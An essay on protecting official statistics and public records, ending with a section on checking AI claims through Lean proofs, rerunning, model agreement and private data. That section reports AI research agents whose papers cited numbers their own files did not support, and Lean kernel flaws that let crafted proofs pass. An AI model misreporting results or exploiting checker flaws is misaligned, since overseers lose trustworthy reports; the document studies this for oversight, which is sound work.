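Congress could permit dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) only for misconduct or neglect, but the courts might not uphold this. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The courts might treat BLS differently because it has much less power over businesses.

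The law on the Census Bureau's director is a more modest model. The president can dismiss the director, but must give Congress written reasons at least 60 days beforehand. If that rule had covered McEntarfer, Trump could still have dismissed her, but he would have had to put the charge of faked figures in writing and wait two months, long enough for Congress to ask for evidence.

A fixed term for the head of a statistical agency offers no protection while the post is vacant. *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), found that only 6 of the 13 main US statistical agencies had a permanent head on 1 July 2026. The Census Bureau had been without a director since early 2025, and the president had not nominated one.

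Reliable data also depends on the staff below the top officials, because they produce the figures. A White House order of June 2026 made about 8,000 federal employees easier to dismiss. They include statisticians in the president's budget office and one manager at an agriculture agency, but the order names no other statistical agency. It is much narrower than former commissioner Erica Groshen had feared, though the administration could extend it.

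European rules also have limits, as a Greek case shows. The European Statistics Code of Practice had given heads of statistical offices sole responsibility for methods and releases since 2005. A Greek court still convicted Andreas Georgiou of sending the deficit figures to the EU without a board vote. The code was not binding law when he sent them in 2010, and the stronger regulation came five years later.

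### Protections that a department can withdraw

Some of the main American protections exist only as departmental policy. *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (Wang, 2026) revealed in August 2026 that the Commerce Department had deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The department oversees the Census Bureau, which had just issued a report with ties to a Trump-aligned think tank. COPAFS's *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions* (2026), a letter from a council of professional associations and its allies, asks the department to restore the ban and explicit protection for whistleblowers.

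Even without the ban, federal law gives statistical agencies some autonomy. A 2024 regulation requires a parent department to let its statistical agency set its own quality standards and decide how to keep data confidential. According to Pierson and colleagues, a Commerce Department order of June 2026 seems to directly undermine this requirement.

The order forbids the Census Bureau from protecting people's privacy through noise infusion, which means adding small random errors to published figures. A table giving the average income of dentists in a village with one dentist would reveal that dentist's income. To prevent this, the bureau can still leave the figure out or combine the village with its neighbours.

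Noise makes figures for small places less accurate, which is a reasonable argument against it, but the other two methods leave some places with no figures of their own. The more basic objection is that the department made a technical decision that the regulation assigns to the agency. The department could do this without dismissing a statistician or openly breaking the law, so the outcome of the dispute will probably depend on whether anyone enforces the regulation.

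### Release dates and early access

A release calendar makes it harder to hold back bad news, because everyone can see when a figure is late. It can't guarantee the figure will be on time. BLS's first jobs report after McEntarfer's dismissal came out on schedule, but the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 delayed the next one from 3 October to 20 November.

A calendar did not protect the American Community Survey either. The survey is the main source of yearly figures on US towns and counties, and on 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau postponed its 2025 results indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blames the ban on noise, which forced the bureau to rework its privacy methods. By December the bureau aimed to release a separate set of five-year averages in January 2027, according to Newsroom America. The calendar at least made the delay obvious, and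 within a month the coalition wrote to the commerce secretary about it.

Early access creates different risks. Ministers argue that they need time to prepare an accurate response to an important figure, but they can also use it to prepare a distraction, and somebody may leak the figure to traders. On 1 June 2018, about an hour before a strong jobs report, Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the numbers. US government bond yields rose at once, because traders guessed that he had seen them. The rules barred officials from commenting until an hour after publication, but there was no penalty for breaking them.

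Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics* reports that a committee of MPs recommended moving control of the UK's rules on early access from ministers to the UK Statistics Authority. The government never did so, but in 2017 ONS stopped giving ministers early access to its own figures. The economist Alexander Kurov and colleagues had noticed that UK markets tended to move in the right direction before ONS releases. They found that this pattern disappeared after the change, which is good evidence that someone had been leaking the figures.

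### What a regulator can do

The Office for Statistics Regulation checks whether UK statistics meet a code of practice and objects when politicians misuse them. *AI tools*, an article on fact-checking software, describes a case that began in November 2021, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson told Parliament that more people were in work than before the pandemic. The number of employees on payrolls had risen from 29 million to 29.3 million, but the total in work, including the self-employed, had fallen from about 33 million to 32.5 million.

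Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, complained to the regulator after Johnson repeated the claim three times. In February 2022 the regulator wrote to Downing Street that the claim was incorrect. The letter did not stop the claim from spreading, and by March 2023 Full Fact's software had found 27 repetitions by various people. But the letter gives checkers an official explanation of why the payroll figure is the wrong one to use.

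The United States has no equivalent. When Trump accused BLS of faking the jobs figures, the replies came from former commissioners, professional associations and journalists.

The regulator was much less useful when the UK's Labour Force Survey failed in October 2023. Withdrawing the survey's accreditation warned users, but the regulator could not hire interviewers or change the ONS budget. ONS had also been publishing the main warning sign, the survey's falling response rates, all along.

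The regulator may be weaker because it belongs to the UK Statistics Authority, whose board also oversees ONS. In 2019 Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee argued in *Restructure body tasked with protecting statistics for public good, urges Committee* that this double role had compromised the authority, and recommended splitting it in two. The regulator now reports to the authority separately from the National Statistician, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government response to the independent review of the UK Statistics Authority*. A complete split would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but the new regulator would still need the power to demand repairs.

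### Auditors from outside

An auditor can examine figures that a national office or its government would rather not examine. After the Greek scandal, the EU gave its statistical office, Eurostat, stronger powers to inspect the records behind deficit and debt figures. Governments that misreport these figures can be fined up to 0.2 percent of GDP. In 2015 the EU fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending.

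These powers help mainly with deficit and debt figures, which matter to every country that shares the euro. The EU has no similar fine for falsifying an unemployment rate. Eurostat's approval of the Greek deficit figures also could not protect Georgiou from Greek prosecutors.

An audit can also separate real failings from political accusations. In 2024 BLS released some inflation and jobs data at the wrong time, a failure that the White House later cited against McEntarfer. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reports that a review by the Labor Department's inspector general found that BLS had made improvements but needed further safeguards. The review gave BLS specific faults to correct without suggesting that it had invented any figures.

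### Stable funding

A statistical office needs enough money to pay its interviewers, and legal independence is of little use without it. Pierson and colleagues found that eight of the 13 US statistical agencies had lost at least 18 percent of their purchasing power since 2009.

Even money that Congress has approved may not be spent. For the 2025 financial year, Congress gave the National Center for Education Statistics $315 million, but the Education Department and the White House budget office agreed to spend only $154 million, according to a budget document from spring 2026. The centre had about 100 staff before the cuts and 12 in July 2026. The American Statistical Association tracks 74 of the centre's studies and data tools, of which 25 are inactive and 9 continue in reduced form.

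Spending more on a survey does not always fix what is wrong with it. Only 38 percent of the farmers surveyed about their planting plans in March 2026 responded, a record low. The Agriculture Department planned to enlarge its next survey of crop acreage by about 35 percent, but a larger sample would not reduce bias if the same kinds of farmers keep refusing to respond. The department's plan to compare its early forecasts with the final figures every year is more promising, because it could reveal the bias.

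Multi-year budgets would help an office keep trained staff and replace old systems. They would not have prevented the UK failure, in which ONS underspent its budget one year and cut the survey the next.

### How Argentina rebuilt its price index

Argentina had to repair a falsified inflation index that almost nobody believed. The government that took office in December 2015 appointed the economist Jorge Todesca to run INDEC, the statistical institute. The previous government had fined him for publishing his own estimates. Graciela Bevacqua, whom that government had removed from work on the price index, returned to direct the technical work.

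In January 2016 Argentina's government declared a statistical emergency, and INDEC, the national statistics agency, suspended its consumer price index. It referred users to the indices of the city of Buenos Aires and the province of San Luis, whose statisticians had kept measuring prices. Without these indices, the country would have had no official measure of inflation for several months.

Bevacqua wanted more time to rebuild the index than Todesca would allow, and she left in February. INDEC published a new index for Greater Buenos Aires in June 2016, with an explanation of its methods, and a national one in July 2017. It also revised its GDP figures as far back as 2004. In September 2016 it published its first poverty rate in about three years, an embarrassing 32.2 percent.

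Trust in the new figures returned at different speeds. The International Monetary Fund lifted its censure in November 2016, 11 months after the change of government. Banks also began to offer mortgages linked to the price index, and these became popular in 2017. A bank loses money on such a loan if the index understates inflation, so the banks' willingness to lend suggests that they believed the new figures. This evidence is not conclusive, because state-owned banks made many of the loans.

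INDEC has never published a corrected price index for 2007 to 2015. Anyone checking a claim about those years still has to use provincial or private figures.

The government changed the people and methods at INDEC, but under a 1968 law the institute is still part of the economy ministry. In February 2026 its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned after the government postponed an index based on more recent household spending. The economy minister said that President Milei wanted to wait until inflation was firmly under control. The existing index is weaker because it uses spending patterns from 2004–05, but it isn't falsified. Still, a politician decided when the statisticians could change their method, a decision that EU rules would have left to Lavagna.

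### Detecting a silently altered file

Outsiders can't stop a government from changing a file, but they can detect the change with a *hash*, or digital fingerprint. This is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's whole contents.

A toy version shows the principle. Take the line "2026 Q2: 0.6" from the growth table of the imaginary country Norland, multiply each digit by its position, and add the results:

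2×1 + 0×2 + 2×3 + 6×4 + 2×5 + 0×6 + 6×7 = 84

If someone changes 0.6 to 0.4, the total falls from 84 to 70. A forger could get past this simple check by altering other digits to bring the total back to 84. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character hash that looks completely different after even a tiny change to the file. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

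Suppose a university library wants to monitor Norland's table.

1. In August it downloads the file, calculates the hash, and stores both with the date.
2. In October it downloads the file again. The new hash is different, so something has changed.
3. A program compares the two copies line by line and finds two changes. Growth in the second quarter of 2026 has gone from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, and growth in 2019 has gone from 1.1 to 1.9 percent.
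4. The library looks for an explanation. The statistical office announced the first change in September as an ordinary revision. No notice mentions the second.

The library now has good evidence of an unannounced change, but the hash can't show who made it, why, or which figure is right. The office may have corrected a typing error and forgotten to say so. If the August file was already wrong, a matching hash would only confirm that a copy contains the same error.

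Hashes also flag many harmless changes, because a new date at the top of a file changes the hash just as a new growth rate does. If the statistical office keeps the only copy of the hash on its own website, anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. Somebody independent has to hold a copy made before the change.

### Dated versions and permanent identifiers

An office can save outsiders this work by keeping every version of a figure. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis does this for thousands of economic series in its ALFRED database. Anyone can look up the US job growth figure that was current on a particular day, so a checker can tell whether a chatbot invented a figure or gave one that was once correct.

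Permanent identifiers keep references working when data moves to a new web address. A digital object identifier, or DOI, is a code for an article or dataset. A registry forwards readers from the code to the current address, which the database's keeper updates after a move. If each version has its own DOI, people who write reference answers can cite the exact figures they used. The American Statistical Association wants US statistical agencies to adopt permanent identifiers and a standard process for preserving old data.

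A DOI can't keep a dataset online if the dataset's owner deletes it, so someone else has to hold copies. Suppose each copy has a 10 percent chance of disappearing within ten years. If three institutions hold copies and their losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent (0.1³). If all three depend on the same grant, that chance could be as high as 10 percent.

### The rescue of US federal data

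Libraries and volunteers had already copied many federal websites by the time US agencies began removing data in January 2025.

| Who | What they saved |
|---|---|
| End of Term Web Archive, a partnership of libraries and archives | More than 500 terabytes of government websites from around the change of administration |
| Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab | More than 311,000 datasets from the government's catalogue, Data.gov |
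| Data Rescue Project, a volunteer network | More than 1,000 datasets, many of them in an archive at the University of Michigan |
| Public Environmental Data Partners | Environmental data and working copies of interactive tools |

Harvard also signed its copies digitally, so users can confirm that nobody has changed them since. The rescue was less complete than readers might assume from the numbers. Data.gov often lists only a link to another page, so a copy may not include the data. Nobody could copy the confidential answers behind published tables, and researchers need those answers to calculate anything new.

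It is also hard to say how much data has been lost. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (2026) reports that people ask the federation's specialists all the time how many datasets have been terminated. A dataset can stay online for years after an agency stops updating it, so a count of dead links would miss it.

Saving a copy of a dataset doesn't keep it up to date. For example, the discontinued survey of how many households struggle to afford food was part of the Census Bureau's monthly household survey. Volunteers can save all its past answers, but those can't show whether hunger rose after the last round. To continue the survey, they would need a random sample of addresses, trained interviewers, and money every year. If their questions or response rates differed from the original survey's, they couldn't tell a real change in hunger from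 an effect of those differences.

One series, the government's database of billion-dollar weather disasters, did continue. Climate Central, a non-profit research group, hired the scientist who had run it and relaunched it in October 2025. The group counted 14 such disasters in the first half of that year, costing about $101 billion. It was able to continue the series because the database combines existing records of damage and needs no interviews. The database still relies partly on other government data, which the administration could also cut.

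### Pressure on the Internet Archive

Many of these efforts depend on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco. Its Wayback Machine has saved more than a trillion web pages and is often the only place where a checker can find an earlier version of a page. In October 2024 attackers stole details of 31 million user accounts and forced the site offline for days. The Archive has also faced expensive copyright lawsuits, losing over books and settling over old music recordings.

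A newer problem is that some news publishers restrict the Archive's access to their sites. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, reported that *The New York Times* was blocking the Archive's crawlers and *The Guardian* was limiting their access. It found that 241 news sites disallowed at least one of these crawlers, though USA Today Co. owned most of those sites. Reddit had already restricted the Wayback Machine in August 2025.

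Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of paying for them. The fear is reasonable because the Archive holds huge numbers of articles in a form that programs can easily read. The Archive replies that it already limits bulk downloading, and that publishers who block it harm the public record without doing much to stop AI companies.

Blocking does the most damage when an article later changes or disappears. If a newspaper quietly corrects a false claim, nobody can show what a chatbot could have read there before the correction.

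A compromise would let the Archive save every page but show recent articles only one at a time, or only after a delay. UK law already lets certain libraries copy British websites under a similar restriction: readers can usually see the copies only on the libraries' premises unless the publisher agrees otherwise. This preserves the evidence for historians, but automatic fact-checkers can't use copies that are available only on site.

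### Whether independence shelters poor management

American and British reformers are responding to different failures. In December 2025 the American Statistical Association made nine recommendations, mostly intended to give statistical agencies more staff, money and support. It asked the administration to exempt the agencies from a hiring freeze, and Congress to fund them as providers of a public good. It also asked for a guarantee that nobody will use data collected for statistics to enforce laws against the people who supplied the data.

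The association has some evidence that trust needs repair. In its polling, the share of US adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent in September. But none of the nine recommendations directly limits a president's power to dismiss a commissioner. The association still supports the 15 recommendations in its 2024 report, but very few have taken effect.

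UK reforms focus on management. In 2025 the government gave the jobs of running ONS and advising the country on statistics to different people, and in September 2026 it appointed André Loranger, previously Canada's chief statistician, as National Statistician. According to UK Parliament, the government and the UK Statistics Authority promised in November to review the leadership structure and to keep Parliament informed about the new labour survey. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) has urged Loranger to give users more influence and to press departments to share data.

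The UK's experience supports a serious objection to independence, which is that it can protect bad managers as well as honest statisticians. Ministers could not easily intervene at ONS, and the board that should have done so was slow to act. According to Beyond the Vote's summary of a parliamentary hearing, ONS identified the problem with response rates in March 2020, but the board's minutes record no concern about it until September 2023. A minister might have questioned a conventional government department with such a record much sooner.

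Defenders of independence answer that Parliament can supply the missing scrutiny. Aston, Brown and colleagues, who lead the Royal Statistical Society and three other organisations, wrote to the parliamentary committee that it could improve ONS without "sacrificing that independence for political control", and asked it to consider taking a larger role. But Parliament's record is mixed. ONS already answered to Parliament while the survey was deteriorating, and the committee held its thorough inquiry only after the failure.

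Still, the objection is stronger against letting a statistics office manage itself independently than against letting it produce its statistics independently. An auditor can ask how many interviewers a survey has, how many households respond and where the money went without having any say over the published unemployment rate. ONS needed someone to ask those questions and insist on answers. Giving ministers control over its methods or release dates would not have produced more interviews, and it would have given every later government a way to hide bad news.

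## Which AI claims can be checked without public reference data

There is a good case that people can check most AI claims without relying on statistical offices and databases, which would make protecting them less important for AI oversight. AI systems now produce a great deal of mathematics, software and research, and this work can include the evidence needed to check it. A computer can check a proof, and anyone with the code can run it again. Models can also check one another, private companies hold their own records, and AI could help repair public records that have fallen behind. If all this works, the decline of a household survey is a serious problem for economists but a minor one for people overseeing AI.

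### Formal proof

The case for checking claims without public reference data is strongest in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs.

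In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. By comparison, people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

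A formal proof spells out every step, including those a mathematician would skip. A program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel uses no outside sources and contains no knowledge of the subject. Such checking is very close to what researchers want from scalable oversight, because a fairly simple program can check work that few people could follow.

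Formal checking can correct the published record. Axiom found 34 noteworthy deviations from the literature that it had to resolve. The most substantial was a flaw in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the flaw by taking another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Someone who checked the classification against the journals would probably have accepted the flawed argument.

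However, the kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but covers all "natural numbers". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well formed but would never accept a proof of it. A misstatement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

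To rule this out, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Hales reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Human experts check what goes into it. The logic of the Fermat proof can be checked without a public record, but Anthropic used one to confirm which theorem Claude had proved.

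Mathlib doesn't yet contain everything needed to state the classification. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no larger family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were loose enough to admit extra groups, the theorem would still be true but weaker.

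Sometimes a paper's Lean code doesn't state its main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who saw the code might assume it had.

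The kernel also needs maintenance. In July 2026 a flaw allowed a malicious program to make it accept a proof of any statement, true or false. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the repair and recommended adding the latest version of a separate checker, nanoda. That is sensible, but two checkers can fail on the same proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more flaws, which an OpenAI researcher found with the company's models. Nanoda had accepted a bogus proof based on one of them. All three flaws required deliberately constructed input, so they matter most when whoever wrote the proof has a reason to cheat.

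Simple precautions catch some invalid proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem. The code exploited a text function that gave one result in Lean's logic and another when compiled. A command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed that this proof depended on trusting the compiler. Lean's comparator, available on the Reservoir package index, checks a proof against a fixed statement and a list of permitted axioms.

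DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue more broadly in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing its proof, and that OpenAI's mass of unreadable papers will overwhelm the people who do this. That is a serious worry about whether anyone will understand the new mathematics, but a weaker argument against using Lean to establish that a theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". Others can test that authority if they have a powerful enough computer. Buzzard's ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

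Theorems can largely be checked without public reference data. But a proof shows only what follows from its definitions and assumptions, so it can't establish the size of an economy.

### Rerunning the work

Anyone can check a model's claim that its change makes a program twice as fast by timing both versions. Repeating a long experiment takes longer, so a checker may instead compare the model's report with the files the experiment produced.

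Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked numbers in papers by AI research agents against the agents' own files. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled 15 open research problems. An AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found that 53 were results the files did not support. Only 6 of these were missing from the files. The other 47 were there but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or measure. One paper reported a "multiplier" of 1.57 that appeared in the files only as a running time of 1.57 seconds.

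Searching the files for each number would therefore miss most of the errors. In the study, such a search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. The researchers' own checker is stricter:

1. It takes a number from the paper, along with the words around it or the labels of its table row and column.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value.
3. It scores how well the words attached to each entry match those in the paper.
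4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. If 0.4573 fits the files as well as the reported 0.4583 does, the match could be a coincidence.

The checker certifies a number only if its score is high enough and beats all ten alternatives. In one paper, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

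The checker certified about 23 percent of the claims. Human labels confirmed 78 of the 85 certified numbers in the sample (92 percent). Most of the numbers it didn't certify were also traceable, so a failure to certify is a reason to look further, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7. On claims the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

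This kind of checking needs no public data, and it suits a world where agents write more of the research. But it depends on the agent keeping complete and honest files, and it shows only where a number came from. If an experiment used the wrong data, the paper and the files will still agree, and rerunning the code on that data will reproduce the mistake. Similarly, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could rerun its calculation on November's survey answers and get 4.0 percent every time, without learning anything about the people who didn't answer.

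Laboratory work allows other checks, such as whether a reaction's reported yield is physically possible. An AI system could do this checking, but somebody first has to test it on cases with known answers. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, planted five errors in a student chemistry result and showed it to the free version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT found three when asked to evaluate the result, and the other two only after being told that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. Once, it identified a mistaken unit but kept a conclusion that depended on it. The pilot was very small, with one chemistry case and 18 responses. Some of the correct answers came from chemical calculation, but others, such as the product's melting point, came from the published literature.

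### Agreement and shared error

Sometimes the numbers in a report are enough to show that it is wrong. Suppose 20 people rate something in whole numbers and the report gives their average as 3.47. Their ratings would have to add up to 69.4, which is impossible. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a test for impossible averages like this, and a program that recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers. The program found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. These tests take little effort and need no outside record, but they would not detect a false average of 3.45, because 20 whole-number ratings can add up to 69.

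Checkers can also compare repeated answers from one model, or answers from several models. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the models may have learned from the same sources.

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions about Norland, and each gets 10 wrong. On four questions, all three give the same outdated figure because they learned it from the same news articles. Each model's other six mistakes are on questions that the other two answer correctly.

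| | Questions | What a checker who accepts only unanimous answers does |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 78 | Accepts the right answer |
| One model wrong | 18 | Investigates |
| All three wrong in the same way | 4 | Accepts the wrong answer |

The comparison catches all 18 individual mistakes, and 95 percent of the accepted answers are right (78 of 82), up from 90 percent for each model alone. But it misses the four errors that the models share, and adding a fourth model that had learned from the same articles would not help. Somebody has to look up the statistical office's current table to find those errors.

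Agreement also depends on which judges a checker compares. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge assess 30 of the research papers. When either judge repeated an assessment, its verdicts on individual criteria matched at least 93 percent of the time. The two judges matched each other only 82 percent of the time, and the second passed 12 papers where the first had passed 6. Someone who saw only one judge's repeated verdicts would have trusted them far too much. The researchers did not have human experts settle the disputed criteria, so it's unknown which judge was more accurate. Huang and colleagues warn that agreement among human annotators also doesn't reveal their shared blind spots.

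### Private data

Payroll companies and online shops record events as they happen, which makes their data the best substitute for official statistics. ADP, a large US payroll company, bases its monthly jobs report on the pay of more than 26 million private-sector workers. It can measure a sudden change in hiring within days, without relying on survey responses. Online prices can be tracked just as quickly and can reveal false official figures, as Cavallo's index did for inflation in Argentina.

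Yet these sources usually rely on official data to represent the whole economy. Suppose a payroll company in Norland has these customers:

| | Jobs at the company's customers | Change in those jobs | All jobs, from official records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 100,000 | +1% | 1,000,000 |
| Factories | 200,000 | −1% | 500,000 |

The company's customers have lost 1,000 jobs overall, a fall of 0.3 percent. But in Norland as a whole, restaurants employ twice as many people as factories. Applying the two growth rates to the official totals gives 10,000 new restaurant jobs and 5,000 lost factory jobs, a net gain of 5,000 jobs, or 0.3 percent. Without the official totals, the company would have mistaken a rise in employment for a fall.

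ADP makes a similar adjustment every year, using the same insurance records that BLS uses for its yearly correction. In 2025 the adjustment lowered ADP's estimate for September by 43,000 jobs, turning a small gain into a reported loss of 32,000. Online price indices also need official data, because a website lists the price of bread but not the share of income households spend on it, which statistical offices get from household surveys.

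If the official series stopped, ADP could go on using the last official totals for months with little harm. Its report for September 2025 came out on the first day of the government shutdown that delayed BLS's own, and it was useful because BLS had published nothing for that month. Over several years, though, the errors could add up. If ADP overstated job growth by half a percentage point a year and nobody corrected it, its estimate of total employment would be about 2.5 percent too high after five years, or roughly four million jobs in the United States.

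Price indices would deteriorate differently, as their spending weights went out of date. If households used to spend 10 percent of their money on electricity and now spend 20 percent, a 30 percent rise in its price adds 6 percent to their costs. An index with the old weights would rise by only 3 percent. Rechecking the online prices would not reveal the error, because they could all be correct.

Private data would still be much better than nothing, especially for following short-term changes. Several companies with different customers could also partly check one another's data. But a company can decide who sees its data. News organisations reported in October 2025 that ADP had stopped giving the Federal Reserve a weekly data series the central bank had used for years.

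### AI as maintainer

AI may also make public records cheaper to maintain, which would weaken the argument that they need much more money and staff. For example, OpenAI's models helped find the flaws in Lean. AI tools have also found wrong answers in benchmarks, and Scientific American reports that Math, Inc.'s systems, which translate proofs into Lean, can detect and correct minor errors in papers.

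AI can also make a good reference work more useful. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a machine-checked version of a 7,500-page open reference on algebraic geometry. The formal version has about 16 million lines of code, and permanent tags link each entry to the human-written text. Anyone who doubts that a formal definition matches what mathematicians mean can follow the link and compare the two. The project also shows how much AI maintenance can depend on earlier human work, because mathematicians had been building the original since 2005.

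Outside mathematics, the maintainer usually has no proof-checking kernel to catch a model's mistakes. Suppose a model filled in the missing product lists for the roughly 47,000 software flaws that the US vulnerability database had left unscheduled in May 2026, and got 95 percent of them right. Users would get nearly 45,000 correct lists and about 2,350 wrong ones. That would be much better than having no lists, provided each one was marked as AI-generated and linked to its evidence.

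The danger arises when a hospital later asks the same model, or one with the same sources, about its software. If the model wrongly left version 4.2 off the list, it might also answer that version 4.2 is safe. The official database would appear to confirm this, but the verification would be circular. An AI auditor could also easily miss the error if it relied on the same incomplete notice from the software company.

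Human analysts can limit this danger without redoing all the work. By checking a random 400 of the new lists against the software itself, or against information the model had not used, they could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points and learn which kinds of product the model tended to miss. The database would need fewer analysts per record, but it would still need some to provide answers that don't come from the model.

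AI is most useful for maintaining records when the evidence for them already exists. It can match a flaw to a product, find a retraction notice or update an article when a new figure comes out. It can also help an interviewer code a household's answers, but someone must first contact the household to get them.

### What is left to public records

| Route | Claims it can check | What it still depends on |
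|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether a theorem follows from its axioms, or a program meets a formal specification | A sound checker and agreed definitions |
| Rerunning | What a program does, whether an experiment repeats, which run produced a number | Complete files, correct input data and sometimes published measurements |
| Consistency | Whether two claims contradict each other, or a reported number is impossible | An outside source to find errors that all the answers share |
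| Private data | Recent changes in payrolls and in the prices of goods sold online | Official totals and weights, and the owner's permission |
| AI maintenance | Whether a record matches the documents behind it | New observations and independent human checks |

These routes cover a large part of what AI systems do, including much of the technical work that people find hardest to judge. They don't cover most claims about how common something is in a whole population, such as rates of unemployment, hunger or child deaths. They also don't cover claims about what an institution did, such as whether a journal retracted a paper or which growth rate a statistical office published first. Private companies and witnesses can sometimes help check these claims, but outsiders usually need a public record to settle them.

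Many practical questions involve both claims that can be checked by calculation and claims that need public data. Suppose an AI adviser tells Norland's government that paying 5,000 crowns to each of the country's 400,000 unemployed people would cost 2 billion crowns. A computer can check the multiplication, but checking the number of unemployed people requires Norland's labour survey.
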